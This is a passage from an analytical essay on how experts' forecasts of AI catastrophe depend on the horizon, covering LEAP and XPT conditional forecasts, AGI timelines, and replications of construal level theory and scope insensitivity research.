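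*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) presented economists and other groups with more detailed scenarios with the same names. Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Under rapid progress, it outperforms all freelance software engineers, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

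The next table gives the median LEAP expert's forecasts of AI catastrophe in each scenario, with the yearly hazards they imply.

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard to end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.017% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The hazard nearly triples after 2030 under slow progress but doesn't rise under rapid progress. The arrival-time model predicts this difference, because a forecaster who assumes very capable AI by 2030 has no reason to expect the hazard to jump when it arrives later. This is probably the best evidence in LEAP that expected progress shapes the curve, although the starting figures are small and rounded. If the 1% was rounded from a figure between 0.5% and 1.5%, the first hazard under rapid progress could be anywhere from 0.5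 to 1.5 times the later one.

The cumulative risk in the rapid scenario still grows tenfold between 2030 and 2100. That rules out the simplest version of the model, in which the danger passes soon after advanced AI arrives. Slow adoption could be one reason for the growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay real-world use. An AI that surpasses humans in a laboratory in 2030 might not run power grids or armies until much later.

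The estimates for the two scenarios also stay far apart. The estimate under rapid progress is about twelve times the one under slow progress for 2030, and five times for both 2050 and 2100. If slow progress only postponed AGI by a decade or two, the gap should nearly close by 2100, as it does in the invented example. The experts may think that slow progress by 2030 makes AGI much less likely this century, or that an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. Their written reasons support the second explanation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller incidents to prompt protective rules first.

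In 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave a weight of 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. For the weighted average to match the panel's overall medians, the moderate scenario would need risks of about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. All three lie between the slow and rapid figures, so the conditional forecasts are consistent with the overall ones. On these weights, the rapid scenario accounts for about three-quarters of the risk by 2030, even though the experts consider it unlikely, and a little under half of the risk by 2100.

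This calculation is rough. An average of medians need not equal the overall median, and the weights are a year older than the risk forecasts. The weights are also forecasts of what share of panelists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match, not ordinary probabilities.

### What a conditional forecast cannot settle

The description of a scenario can influence the estimates people give. Someone who reads about machines that outperform people at nearly everything before estimating the chance of a disaster may feel that a higher number is expected. Someone who answers for both scenarios will also notice that the survey compares them, and may hesitate to give the same figure twice.

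The forecasts for other dangers offer a partial check on whether the rapid-progress scenario simply made experts gloomier. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, the AI risk was 2% and made up roughly 30% of the total, which implies a total of nearly 7% and, again, about 5% for everything else. If the experts had become gloomier in general, their estimates of the other risks should have gone up too. This check can't rule out that reading about powerful AI led them to raise only their estimates of AI risk.

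The slow scenario also has problems as a baseline. The critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that it describes AGI, or something close to it, by the end of 2030. Respondents had to choose the best match, so "slow" should also cover worlds in which AI improves less than described. But anyone who takes the description literally is comparing fast progress with very fast progress. The fivefold gap would then understate how much of the risk depends on AI advancing at all.

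An expert who learned that AI progress had been rapid would also infer that governments had not slowed it down and that companies had probably raced each other. Some of the extra risk in a forecast conditional on rapid progress comes from those circumstances rather than from the speed itself. Even a perfectly reasoned conditional forecast therefore doesn't measure what would happen if someone sped AI up. The comparison still helps in interpreting the shape of the curve, because it shows what experts would expect if the technology arrived early.

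The XPT's conditional forecasts are harder to interpret. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that their median was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts when the assumption was transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

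The size of the superforecasters' increase is plausible. Their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, so if all of the extinction risk from AI came from futures with AGI by then, assuming AGI by 2070 would multiply the estimate by nearly eight. A smaller increase makes sense if some of the risk comes from AGI that arrives later.

Besides changing the assumption, the follow-up survey dropped the requirement that AI be the cause of extinction and didn't repeat the tournament's definition of extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% in the main tournament, so the wider question could account for much of the apparent increase. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the people who answered the follow-up had given lower AI estimates than the full group. The experts' rise to 6% is better evidence that arrival matters, but only 23 of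 them answered.

### People who expect AGI soon

Under the arrival-time model, people with short timelines should give high near-term risk estimates. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and researchers from the field answered a survey that defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

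This group's estimates for 2100 mostly reflect how dangerous they think AGI is, because nearly all of them expect it long before then. The dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2027 to 2045, and their risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Under the simple model, we would expect a weak link, because a ten-year disagreement about when AGI arrives has little effect on the total risk by 2100 if both dates fall well before then.

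A flat curve would be a more direct test. If the danger came soon after arrival, a person with the group's median answers should put about half of the 25% risk before the end of 2033. The survey asked about risk at only one date, so it doesn't show whether respondents would have done that. The respondents were also far from typical. People go to such a summit because they already think these risks deserve attention, and the results cover only those who agreed to share their answers. The outcome the survey asked about was also broader than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

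In September 2026, several people at AI companies publicly discussed risk over much shorter horizons. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within ten years in a reply agreeing with Coxon. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

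Others were less willing to estimate the risk. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability to give literal extinction. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% reasonable, but had told CNN the month before that anyone giving such estimates was making a wild guess, according to Scribner.

Short timelines explain only part of the gap between Hubinger's estimate and the LEAP panel's. At the panel's overall hazard rates, its median risk of catastrophe by September 2036 would be about 0.8%. Under rapid progress, it would be about 2.2%. Hubinger's minimum of 10%, which is for extinction alone, is still more than four times as high. Hubinger must also consider advanced AI much more dangerous once it exists than the panel does. If there were a 50% chance of such AI within the decade, for instance, a total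 risk above 10% would require a risk above 20% once it arrived.

### How quickly timelines move

If expected arrival dates drive the risk curve, news about AI should shift it, especially at the near end. LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. It used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

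AI capabilities changed faster than those opinions. The evaluation group METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

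If such news moved every date in the LEAP timeline above five years earlier and the danger per arrival stayed the same, the risk by 2030 would more than double, the risk by 2050 would rise from 2.5% to about 2.9%, and the risk by 2100 would hardly change. If the panel's 2100 figure also jumped, its members would probably have changed their minds about the danger as well as the dates.

### Why the hazard might fall again

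In the simple model, the hazard declines late in the century because AGI can arrive only once. In the invented example, the forecaster with the long timeline has a hazard of about 0.1% a year until 2050 and 0.04% afterwards, because by then AGI has probably arrived and the danger that came with it has passed. The hazard declines for a different reason if a forecaster doubts whether AI is dangerous at all and grows more confident that it isn't with every safe year.

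The danger might also pass because people learn to manage the technology. XPT participants argued that safety research would grow, that AI could help with it, and that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. If those arguments are right, the danger would be greatest while AI is already powerful but the defences are still new. If instead dangerous systems spread to more people and each improvement brings a new transition, the hazard would stay high or keep rising.

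The two groups in the XPT seem to have disagreed about whether the danger from AGI would pass. Given AGI by 2070, the experts put the chance of extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. Their average hazard in the 22nd century is about 0.01% a year, roughly a seventh of what it is before 2100, which suggests a dangerous transition that ends. The superforecasters went from 1% to 3%, or about 0.02% a year after 2100. That is higher than their average from 2022 to 2100, and it is lower than their average from 2070 to 2100 only if nearly all of the risk before 2100 falls in those three decades. They may have expected a small danger that persists, but the question didn't specify a cause of extinction, so the risk they added for the 22nd century also includes nuclear war and everything else.

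In LEAP's rapid scenario, the hazard also falls after 2050, to about half its earlier rate. Respondents had to assume that very capable AI arrives by 2030, so the fall can't come from AGI becoming less likely to arrive in later decades. Either they expected the world to adapt, or they doubted that even very capable AI would be dangerous.

### A timeline is also a long-range forecast

The arrival-time model explains the risk curve using AI timelines, which are also uncertain. If people think less carefully about distant dates, their timelines may be as unreliable as their risk estimates, and multiplying the two won't remove the error. A forecaster who vaguely feels that "anything could happen by 2100" might give a high chance of AGI and a high chance of catastrophe for the same poor reason. The two answers would then be consistent with each other, but they would be little evidence about what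 will happen.

Timeline estimates vary with the definition of advanced AI. The XPT's superforecasters gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound change. They gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by the same date. In the simple model, the choice of definition would change the estimated danger per arrival severalfold.

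Professional modellers have the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to take over coding from human engineers. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model shifted the group's median date by roughly three to five years, more than the new evidence about AI had. Early in 2026, the group found that coding agents were improving faster than it had expected, and by August its timelines were slightly shorter again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group also sees nothing close to a consensus among experts on when AGI will arrive.

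Events can correct AI timelines within a few years. METR's measurements, for example, already show whether a forecast for the end of 2026 was too cautious. No comparable check exists for estimates of how dangerous highly capable AI would be once it arrived, and experts may disagree most about that. In their survey on economic effects, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would progress. If the same is true of catastrophe, better timelines would improve risk forecasts for 2030 considerably but those for 2100 only a little.

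## Whether people judge distant events differently

Forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive still have to imagine what it would do in a world decades away. Since the late 1990s, psychologists have argued that people picture distant events more abstractly than near ones. If they are right, distance itself could explain part of the difference between an estimate for 2030 and one for 2100. Early experiments suggest that distance could raise or lower long-range estimates, but large replications have found much weaker effects.

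### Construal level theory

*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) proposes that people represent a distant event by a few general features that convey its essence, and a near event by its concrete and incidental details. Someone might think of a good deed next year as "helping another person" but the same deed tonight as handing a dollar to a stranger on the subway. A person's construal level is how abstractly (high) or concretely (low) they picture an event.

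People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and they can often put off thinking about those details until then. Trope and Liberman suggest that people therefore come to associate distance with abstraction, and keep thinking abstractly about distant events even when they know just as much about them as about near ones. A forecaster who knows little about 2100 has to think in generalities, but under this theory a later date would have the same effect even if the forecaster knew as much about it as about an earlier one.

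*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) describes four ways an event can feel distant: in time, in space, in social closeness, and in how hypothetical it is. An AI catastrophe in 2095 is further away in time than one in 2029, but the 2029 catastrophe is more hypothetical, because LEAP's median expert considers a catastrophe by 2030 much less likely than one by 2100. According to the theory, people think about distant events more abstractly, but because these two kinds of distance conflict, that doesn't settle which catastrophe a panelist would picture more concretely.

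### How the experiments work

A typical experiment randomly assigns people to a near or a distant version of the same event and measures how abstractly they describe it. In a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope, 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities either "tomorrow" or "next year". For each activity, they chose between a description of how someone does it and a description of why. For "locking a door", the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Each participant's score was the number of "why" descriptions they chose.

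The people who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions than those who imagined tomorrow. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) put the effect at d = 0.92, meaning the two groups' average scores differed by 0.92 standard deviations. At that size, a random member of the "next year" group would have a more abstract score than a random member of the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

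Trope and Liberman also describe an experiment in which people sorted 38 objects for an event such as a camping trip. Participants used fewer and broader groups when the event was months away than when it was the coming weekend. In another study, people listed what they expected to happen on a good day or a bad day. The good day seemed better, and the bad day worse, when it was a year away instead of tomorrow. If the same thing happened with AI forecasts, people would picture 2100 as closer to a stereotype of success or disaster, and expect fewer mixed outcomes than they do for 2030.

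Researchers can also reverse the experiment by first putting people into an abstract or concrete frame of mind and then asking for a judgment, such as a probability. This design is closer to what a forecaster does.

### Abstraction and probability

Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*, tested whether unlikely events seem distant in the same way as events far in the future. In their first study, 95 students at New York University read four scenarios, including a camping trip that depended on the weather. In half of the booklets, every event was almost certain to happen, with a 95% chance of sun for the trip. In the other half, every event was almost certain not to happen. The students then sorted 37 or 38 related items into groups for each scenario. Those who expected the events not to happen used fewer groups.

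Six more studies had similar results. When an event was unlikely, participants preferred general descriptions of it and divided ongoing behaviour into fewer units. They were also better at finding the overall pattern in visual information and worse at noticing details missing from a picture. Because a good mood can also make people think more broadly, the researchers measured mood in many of the studies to rule it out as the cause.

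In all seven studies, the researchers varied how likely events were and measured how abstractly participants thought about them, so the results don't show how people arrive at a probability. Wakslak and Trope tested the reverse effect in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* (2009). They put participants into an abstract or a concrete mindset in several ways and then asked for various probability judgments. People in the abstract mindset gave lower probabilities, even when the exercise that produced the mindset had nothing to do with the events they were judging. If unlikely events seem remote, picturing an event from afar may also make it seem unlikely. Wakslak (2012) argued that earlier findings on probability judgment broadly fit this view, although findings that fit a theory in hindsight support it less strongly than new experiments would.

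These results imply that distance should make AI risk estimates rise less with the horizon. People would think more abstractly about a later date and so give a lower probability. Estimates for 2100 would then be too low compared with estimates for 2030, and forecasters' reasons for expecting more danger later would have to outweigh this effect for their estimates to rise. Insensitivity to the horizon also makes estimates rise less. On this evidence, a critic who blames abstract thinking for the high figures for 2100 is wrong about the direction of the effect.

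Professionals may respond differently from students. barfblog's *Estimating risk* quotes part of the abstract of a 2015 paper by Eva Lermer and colleagues, who found that concrete thinking makes risks seem more likely. They suggest that a change of mindset could make lay people's estimates of both small and large probabilities more accurate. A concrete mindset could also improve professional risk managers' estimates of common events, but an abstract mindset did not improve their estimates of extremely unlikely ones. AI experts probably resemble the risk managers more than the lay people, and they consider a catastrophe by 2030 extremely unlikely. An effect found in students may therefore be weaker or absent in a panel such as LEAP.

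### Confidence in a theory

Abstract thinking could also make people more confident in their predictions. Trope and Liberman point out that an abstract picture leaves out the incidental details that normally make people doubt a prediction. Someone could therefore feel at least as confident about next year as about tomorrow, even though people usually know less about the distant future and so should be less confident about it.

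Trope and Liberman describe an experiment at Tel Aviv University in which students read an essay in favour of Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon. The researchers told some students that the writer had expressed a personal opinion, and others that the writer had been instructed to argue for withdrawal. All the students then estimated how likely the writer was to support withdrawal in other situations, such as a conversation with friends. When the situations were a day away, students who knew about the instructions gave more moderate estimates than those who didn't. When the situations were a year away, both groups gave high estimates. They seem to have relied on a simple idea of the writer's attitudes and ignored the reason to doubt it.

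*Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) reports similar results from four studies. Participants who used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments were more confident when the experiments were further in the future. When they predicted their own scores on a distant test, they ignored whether the questions would be multiple-choice or open-ended and relied on how much they thought they knew in general.

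The effect on an AI forecast would depend on the forecaster's theory. One person may believe that any sufficiently capable machine will resist human control, and another may believe that societies always adapt to new technology. If both trust their theories more for distant events, the first will give a higher risk estimate and the second a lower one. The table gives an invented example in which each forecaster takes a weighted average of their own theory's estimate and an outside estimate of 2%.

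| Invented forecaster | Estimate from own theory | Half the weight on own theory | Four-fifths of the weight on own theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20% | 11% | 16.4% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 1.05% | 0.48% |

The worried forecaster's estimate starts about ten times as high as the sceptic's and ends up 34 times as high. Greater confidence would raise the median of a panel of mostly worried people and lower that of a panel of mostly sceptics. The clearest sign of this confidence would be disagreement that grows with the horizon, after allowing for the extra years of exposure.

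The XPT medians don't show overconfidence at long range. The AI experts' estimate of catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times theirs for 2100. If both groups had assumed a constant annual risk, the ratio would have stayed nearly the same. Beliefs about timing or the coarseness of the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate for 2030 could have lowered the ratio, so a stronger effect may be hiding overconfidence at long range. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk gave extreme answers only at long range, which fits the idea better, though beliefs about timing could explain that too.

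### Optimism and practical obstacles

People have more positive expectations of distant outcomes than of near ones, according to research cited by Trope and Liberman, including a 1993 paper by Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec. A student may feel surer of doing well in an exam next term than in one this afternoon. This kind of optimism could lower or raise estimates of AI risk for 2100. A researcher who is optimistic about making AI safe would give a lower estimate, while one who is optimistic about building AGI would expect it sooner and might give a higher one.

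Another explanation for some of this optimism, from Trope and Liberman, is that people give practical difficulties less weight when an event is far away. In one of their studies, participants planned 67.5 hours of activities for the following week but 81.5 hours for a week a year later. For the near week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else, with a correlation of −0.42. For the distant week the correlation was 0.09, as if time for one activity no longer had to come from another.

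Practical difficulties also come up in arguments about AI risk. Many XPT participants thought extinction unlikely because remote populations would be so hard to reach. If people give that obstacle less weight when forecasting for 2100 than for earlier dates, their estimates of extinction should rise more steeply than their estimates of catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimates followed this pattern, but that may instead be because they expected extinction to require later technology.

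### Whether the effects replicate

In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined the published evidence for the theory in a meta-analysis. According to Calderon and colleagues, they concluded that psychological distance had a medium-sized effect on both abstraction and the judgments that supposedly follow from it. A meta-analysis can overestimate an effect if journals prefer positive results or researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked. In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method designed to correct for such bias, and their estimate of distance's effect on abstraction was close to zero. They also found far more positive results than studies of that size should have produced.

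The correction has been controversial. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method can pull a real effect towards zero twice, first through its starting assumptions about the effect's size and again through the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect. But the same blog's earlier *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), which used a different method, found no credible evidence for construal level effects after accounting for questionable research practices. The post also served as a prediction for a large replication that other researchers were planning, though it acknowledged that such a large sample might produce a statistically significant result.

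New experiments can provide stronger evidence than another reanalysis of the old ones. According to an abstract for SIPS (2025), a conference on improving psychological research, a team repeated 20 randomly selected published construal level studies, and 19 failed to replicate. The new samples were 2.5 times as large as the originals, with 6,513 participants in all. Calderon and colleagues also mention two earlier tests of whether distance makes people think abstractly. Their own 2020 replication of the likelihood research did not support the original finding. In 2021, Sánchez and colleagues found effects in the expected direction, but much smaller than the published ones.

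Calderon and colleagues reported the results of the large replication in April 2026. They collected data from 11,775 people through 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments, all using the questionnaire with descriptions such as "securing the house". The experiments on time and space closely repeated published studies. The team adapted the same designs for social distance and likelihood because no suitable original studies existed.

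| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Average abstract choices, near and distant | Effect, d (95% confidence interval) | Effect in original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 9.09 and 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Space | Home city; distant city in the same country | 8.31 and 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 |
| Social closeness | Similar person; dissimilar person | 10.60 and 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | No suitable original |
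| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | 4.53 and 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | No suitable original |

Imagining activities next year instead of tomorrow led people to choose an average of about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19. A random person from the "next year" group would have a more abstract score than a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect also varied by activity, with five of the 19 showing a clear effect in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction.

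A flaw in the questionnaire explains why the result for social distance went against the theory. Many of the abstract descriptions also sound more positive, and people chose positive descriptions for someone similar to themselves. Adjusting for this removed the effect of social distance and raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12.

These results also help explain why the earlier literature was so positive. The typical experiment had about 70 participants, and half of the earlier studies were too small to reliably detect any effect below 0.68. Small studies detect an effect of 0.08 only when chance greatly exaggerates it, so published successes would make the effect look far larger than it is.

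### What defenders of the theory say

According to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they answered in, and some translations lost the original meaning. The commentary also describes the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded. It reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment, both of which show an effect of temporal distance.

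About 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions, but when Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the estimated effect of time stayed at 0.08. The results didn't appear to vary by country or language, which makes it less likely that poor translations hid a large effect. The criticism of the distance manipulations is harder to dismiss. People rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow, but each person rated a manipulation from an experiment they hadn't taken part in, so those ratings didn't measure how distant the events felt during the task.

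The questionnaire also covers only one kind of abstraction, describing why an action is done instead of how. A person could group objects more broadly without choosing more "why" descriptions. Calderon and colleagues tested five measures beforehand by asking people to think abstractly or concretely, and only this one worked as intended on a computer. The instruction changed people's answers strongly, with an effect of 1.42, so the small effect of distance isn't due to answers that never change. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises questions about measurement and argues for revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures.

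Both sides may be right that time has some effect, since the replication also found one. For risk forecasts, the size of the effect matters more than whether the theory is correct.

### How much distance could change a risk estimate

The replication did not test whether abstract thinking lowers probability estimates or whether distance makes people more confident in theories, and both findings might be sound. But if a later date hardly changes how abstractly people think, it can't change their estimates much through abstract thinking.

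A rough calculation shows how much this effect could change a forecast. Suppose that forecasters' estimates vary widely, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of ten. Suppose also that thinking one standard deviation more abstractly lowers a forecaster's estimate by one standard deviation, which is a generous assumption. If distance makes people think 0.08 standard deviations more abstractly, it would divide their estimates by 10^0.08, or about 1.2. A forecaster who would otherwise have said 5% would then say about 4.2%. The estimate would be about 3.5% at the top of the confidence interval, 0.16, and about 0.6% with the original effect of 0.92.

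The early experiments imply a bias large enough to change the whole curve, but the bias implied by the replication would be hard to notice. A factor of 1.2 could explain little of the steep rise in the XPT's hazards after 2030, even if it raised the estimates for later years.

The calculation assumes that the difference between tomorrow and next year is a fair guide to the difference between 2030 and 2100. Next year was the distant condition in these experiments, but it is the nearest horizon in most AI risk forecasts. AIRO's 12-month forecast would count as distant, and LEAP's dates are all much later than any the participants considered. The shift towards abstraction may keep growing over decades, as Trope and Liberman's principle suggests, or most of it may happen within the first year. If most of it happens that early, forecasters would picture 2030 and 2100 about equally abstractly,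 and the theory would explain little of the difference between their estimates for the two dates.

### The "far mode" argument

People have also applied construal level theory more loosely in debates about AI risk. The economist Robin Hanson popularised the terms "near mode" and "far mode" for concrete and abstract styles of thinking. A reader used the idea in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. In that project, people concerned about AI and sceptics discussed the risk for eight weeks without their views coming much closer together.

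The two groups differed too little on questions about the years to 2030 to explain their disagreement about 2100. The commenter inferred that whatever divided them must have affected only their long-range estimates and stayed the same throughout the project. The commenter suggested that the cause was personality. Estimating existential risk by 2100 requires averaging over a huge number of complicated possible futures with little concrete evidence. In far mode, people would fall back on a general sense of whether strange and terrible things are common or rare. Neurotic people may see the world as more dangerous, and people who are very open to new ideas may take unusual threats more seriously.

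This hypothesis is reasonable, and the commenter proposed testing it by comparing the two groups' personality scores. Without those scores, it rests on a pattern that has other explanations. Different beliefs about when dangerous AI will arrive would produce the same pattern, and a firm belief about how AI works would also persist through eight weeks of discussion.

The groups' answers about the next thousand years, the longest horizon in the same project, are also hard to reconcile with the argument. They were closer together than the answers about 2100, although the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm. If the argument were right, differences in personality should have influenced the thousand-year answers more, because that question is more abstract.

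A more basic weakness is that "far mode" can explain almost any answer. If the estimate for 2100 is high, one can say the forecaster relied on a dramatic story about machines taking over. A low estimate could come from a comforting story about progress, or from finding the danger too remote to seem real. An explanation that fits both answers can't show that either one is biased. The experiments on abstract mindsets support a more definite prediction, but in the direction of long-range estimates being too low.

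Part of the commenter's reasoning doesn't depend on construal level theory. Forecasters have to rely more on general beliefs when predicting 2095 than when predicting 2029 because they know much less about it. The replications gave both groups the same information and changed only the distance, so their weak results don't show that experts picture 2100 in as much detail as 2030. They suggest that if experts think about 2100 more abstractly, it is probably mainly because they know so little about it. Relying on general beliefs may be the best anyone can do, but it leaves more room for disagreement.

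### What carries over to AI experts

Participants in the large replication were 21.6 years old on average, and most of the laboratories gave them course credit. They spent about eight minutes choosing descriptions of activities such as painting a room. The XPT and LEAP forecasters, by contrast, gave written reasons for their answers. Their thinking about specific ways a disaster might happen could reduce any effect of distance. It could also make some forecasters more attached to a theory, which the research on confidence suggests would cause problems.

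No published experiment appears to have varied only how far in the future an AI catastrophe, or any other existential risk, would occur. Existing forecasts are a poor substitute because a later date also brings more years of exposure and more advanced technology. The rising curve from language models doesn't isolate the effect of distance either, since the models learned from what people write about the future.

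A fairly simple experiment could test whether people judge distant events differently. Researchers could ask half of a panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe between 2031 and 2035, and ask the other half about 2091 to 2095. Both groups would assume the same AI systems, the same safeguards and no earlier catastrophe. The periods are equally long, so the estimates couldn't differ because one period allows more time for a catastrophe. Half of each group could first write out, step by step, how a catastrophe might happen. If the estimates differ because people think more abstractly about the later period, writing out the steps should make the difference smaller.

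The hard part would be getting people to accept the assumptions. Someone asked to imagine the AI of 2031 still in use in 2091 may also imagine sixty years of improvements in defence or political decline. A parallel question about asteroids would help, because the danger they pose barely changes within a century. If people estimated a different risk from asteroids for the 2090s than for the 2030s, distance in time would be a likely cause.

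An expert panel would be too small to detect an effect the size of the one in the large replication, because that would take about 4,900 participants. With LEAP's 339 experts split into two groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. If one standard deviation again corresponds to a factor of ten, an effect of that size would double or halve the typical estimate. A null result would not rule out smaller biases, but it would make distance an unlikely explanation for a hazard that rises fivefold or thirtyfold after 2030.

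## When people ignore the length of the period

Forecasters who barely notice how many years a question covers will give much the same answer for 2030 as for 2100. Their published estimates could then rise less steeply with the horizon than their real beliefs about the danger.

### Scope insensitivity

In the standard example of scope insensitivity, separate groups of survey respondents said they would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains this as a substitution. People ask themselves how much the thought of a dying bird upsets them instead of working out what so many birds are worth, so they ignore the number of birds.

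Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, links these surveys to forecasters' difficulty distinguishing shorter deadlines from longer ones. In early 2012, for instance, there were good arguments both for and against expecting the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, to lose power. His army was suffering mass defections and fighting had reached the capital, but he had well-armed supporters and strong regional allies. Someone who found the arguments evenly balanced might put the chance of his fall at 50% without considering the deadline.

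Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a test of this in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that Assad's regime would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters in the tournament gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

If the ordinary forecasters' 40% for three months was right and the hazard stayed constant, the chance over six months would be 64%. Their 41% for six months implies that a regime that survived the first three months would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. At a constant hazard, the superforecasters' 15% for three months would become 28% for six, close to their estimate of 24%. Nobody answered both questions, so the superforecasters took the deadline into account without seeing a second one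 for comparison.

The Assad question is an extreme case. On other questions that Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters did adjust for the length of the period, though too little. The results also don't show whether forecasters who neglected the deadline gave too low a probability for the longer period or too high a probability for the shorter one, though Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

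### How people combine small risks

Long periods are also hard to judge because the risk in any one year can seem too small to matter. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used this to explain why so few American drivers wore seat belts. They estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, or fifty years of driving at 800 trips a year, the chance of death is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

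The researchers argued that people can only worry about so many things, so they ignore the dangers whose probability seems closest to zero. Each safe trip also rewards a driver for not wearing a seat belt. In an earlier experiment by the same team, players of a farm management game could insure against several hazards with the same expected loss. Only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing the farm, while 73% insured against a 1-in-4 chance of a small loss.

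To see whether a longer view would encourage seat belt use, Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper. Half read the odds for a single trip, and the others read the odds for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 10% of the single-trip group expected to change their use of seat belts, compared with 39% of the lifetime group. Compulsory protection, such as belts or air bags, was supported by 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

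The two sets of odds describe the same danger, so people who could easily convert one into the other should have reacted alike. But the researchers also gave the single-trip group a short argument that seat belts were unnecessary, and the lifetime group one that they were important. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the odds from the effect of the arguments, and it measured people's intentions, not their behavior.

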